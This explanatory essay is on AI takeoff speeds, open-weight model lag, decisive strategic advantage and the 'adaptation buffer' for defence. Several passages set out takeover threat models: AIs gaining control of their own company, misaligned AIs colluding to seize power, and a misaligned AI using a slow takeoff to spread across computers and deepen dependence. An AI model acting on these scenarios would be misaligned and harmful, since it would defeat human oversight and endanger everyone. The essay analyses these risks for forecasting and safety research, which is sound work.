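Other people's AIs are part of the defence against any one AI. Hanson expects AI progress to be spread across the world because most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. A team would need an unusually large advance to jump far ahead of the others.

In 2018 Hanson proposed a way to test whether a few breakthroughs matter unusually much in machine learning. In most research fields, citations are spread among papers in much the same way, after adjusting for the field's average. If machine learning is different, its citations should be concentrated in unusually few papers. Hanson expected that they would not be.

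Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence against Hanson, because it used nothing people had learned about playing Go and still played better than any earlier program. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. A reader raised a harder case for Hanson, the first atomic bomb. It needed many small improvements, none of which produced any explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

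In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx's prediction that a monopolist would come to control each industry. Economists have since found that firms have reason to do a job themselves when it needs close coordination with their other work or when contracts with outsiders are difficult. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks the same will be true of AI and likes Drexler's idea of many narrow AI services from separate suppliers.

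Critics of that idea expected a single system trained on a whole job to beat one assembled from parts. They have largely been right, since one general model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. But several companies sell such models, so Hanson could still be right that no company will dominate. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he also thought AI was at least a century away. That estimate now looks far too long, but his argument about small advances does not depend on it.

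*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the main heir to Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy and the armed forces. Whoever built the stronger AI would then face opponents with AI nearly as good. Yudkowsky replied that having nearly all of a technology often brings almost none of its effects. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

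### How close the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly others can follow the leaders. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. By that measure, open models have also been improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

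On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is probably wider than any of these figures.

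Christiano's picture fits this evidence fairly well so far. But a gap of a few months may be small only at AI's current pace of progress.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In his essay, Kokotajlo accepts, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of the future as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that a single AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but if technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months.

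If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. At a hundred times the old pace, it equals fifty years. Kokotajlo gives a range of 15 to 150 years, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. He treats a 30-year lead as decisive, and a six-month lead would reach that at about 60 times the old pace. At a hundred times, the four-month lag of today's open models would equal 33 years.

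Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet", keeping their own discoveries secret while using everything others publish. He doubts that spying and leaks would speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. Some signs of this secrecy have already appeared, such as Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's public report.

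Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, it can make up the same 100 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

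Whether the leader can do this depends on where its progress comes from. If two projects share nothing, Kokotajlo compares them to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. A car that sets off three seconds before the other stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind behind both cars, and the lead in time shrinks.

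The calculation of five or fifty years therefore assumes that the leader is still six months ahead after progress speeds up. If its lead in ideas does not grow, a rival working at ten times the old pace will close the gap in 18 days.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of the government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, perhaps after the company's own AIs had gained control of the company.

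Rivals that cannot catch up might sabotage the leader instead. Some strategists expect countries to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A slow takeoff would give rivals more time to notice someone pulling ahead and to act. Sabotage could stop a takeover by a single project, but it could also start a war.

### When the rivals are AIs

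Even if no AI gets ahead of the others, they could take over together. In a discussion of his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AIs deciding it is time to leave their human allies and form their own coalition, which he compares to a coup or a revolution. Drexler proposes ways to prevent such collusion.

Suppose ten companies have AIs of similar strength, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that any six misaligned AIs would cooperate and could take over. If the ten chances are independent, the probability that at least six are misaligned is about 1 in 7,000. If the companies all use the same methods, so that their AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, the probability is 1 in 10, which makes ten companies no safer than one. Having many developers therefore helps much less if they copy each other's training methods.

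A slow takeoff could also be harder for aligned AIs. One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay pointed out that in a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI would only have to be capable enough to stop people from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, it might have to compete with misaligned AIs already in use. If keeping an AI safe makes it less capable, the aligned AI would be at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasted.

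### The adaptation buffer

Rivals can match the leaders within months, which helps keep power balanced but also spreads dangerous abilities quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability first appearing in the most advanced AI and becoming widespread. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

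The buffer is temporary because any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to train, even as the best AI gets more expensive. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. To show why permanent restrictions would fail, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Soil contains traces of uranium, so the authorities would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

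Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, enforcing the controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should put more effort into adapting to advanced AI.

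Toner suggests using the buffer to build the kind of defences Narayanan and Kapoor want, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and to develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities. Better forecasts would also let defenders start earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

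She does not offer the buffer as protection against takeover. It works when responsible developers have an ability before criminals do. A misaligned AI at a leading company would have the ability from the start, so defenders would have no buffer against it unless they had foreseen the ability. Still, measures against criminals might also hinder such an AI, because it would probably need to get into many of the same computers and laboratories.

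The buffer also shrinks as AI speeds up, for the same reason that Kokotajlo's leads do. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was about as good at computer security tasks as the best closed models had been 6–7 months earlier. If open models stayed equally far behind in ability but AI progressed ten times as fast, defenders would have about three weeks instead of 6–7 months.

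### How defenders use their time

Encryption is one example. The widely used RSA method relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. In 2020 researchers factored an RSA challenge number 829 bits long, a record at the time. AI might make it possible to break longer keys, for example by adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics chips.

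Defenders have known for decades that the remedy is a longer key, which is far harder to break. The slow part is finding and replacing every old device and program that still uses a short one. Extra years do not help if owners ignore the problem, and a new key cannot protect messages an attacker recorded while the old one was in use.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a fix shows anyone who can read the code where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The faster AI can do this, the less time defenders have to test a fix before installing it.

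Installing security fixes in a hurry is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The update was meant to help the company's software detect new attacks, and CrowdStrike had not tried it on a small group of customers first.

CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but it also means some customers wait longer for protection that works. A slower takeoff would let defenders test more of their fixes before releasing them, as long as attackers' AI also improved more slowly.

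### The 2023 case for a slow, continuous takeoff

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Two writers outside OpenAI tried to make the best case for this view, and added that progress should also be continuous.

They argued that researchers could experiment on very powerful AI during such a takeoff and use each generation to help align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6. Governments usually regulate a technology after they have seen it, so they would have time to respond to powerful AI before AGI arrived. Ordinary people would meanwhile learn to use AI well and resist its harmful uses. A sudden jump, by contrast, could take AI beyond existing safety measures.

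They also warned that pausing too early could cause such a jump. If chips keep improving while developers wait, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it.

One reader tried to estimate the downside of a pause. The estimate assumed that better algorithms and better chips each supply half of AI progress, and that only algorithms stop improving during a six-month pause. Better chips would still add three months' worth of AI progress, so people would gain six months before takeoff but lose three during it. The pause would be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another reader guessed that, for alignment research, time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time before it.

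Others objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. One doubted that people could test whether an AI was aligned once it was cleverer than they were. Another thought that if AI eventually became capable enough, society might be unable to adapt, whatever the pace of takeoff.

The case also relied on conditions that have since changed. In 2023 the leading developers were few, Western and mostly willing to discuss AI risk, so it was easier to imagine them agreeing to slow down together. Now a Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind theirs. An agreement among the Western companies would gain much less time unless Chinese developers joined it.

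*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* is more cautious. It suggests that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well but not safer in every respect, because weaker AI would cause huge economic and social changes before AI became superhuman. Those changes might improve defences or leave governments too busy to work on them.

### When extra time favours defence

Extra time favours defence if it lets people finish preparing before a dangerous ability spreads. Suppose power companies need a year to protect themselves against a kind of attack the best AI has just learned. If open models learn it six and a half months later, the companies will be exposed for five and a half months. If AI progressed half as fast and open models stayed equally far behind in ability, the companies would have 13 months, enough to finish. At today's pace, they would also finish in time if a good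 forecast let them start six months earlier.

The companies would benefit more if they had better AI than their attackers and could trust it. It also helps when one repair can protect many people. A fix to widely used software can do this, but only if people install it.

Attackers benefit from extra time when defenders do little with it. A criminal who needs only one way in can keep searching thousands of old systems that nobody updates. A misaligned AI could also use the years of a slow takeoff to gain access to more computers and make more people depend on it, though each attempt might expose it.

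Sometimes extra time mainly adds competitors. Suppose each leading developer has an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of an AI that could cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 6% with three developers and about 45% with thirty. The extra developers may still make people safer if their AIs can contain the one that escapes. If they can't, each developer would have to become ten times as safe to bring the risk back down to 6%.
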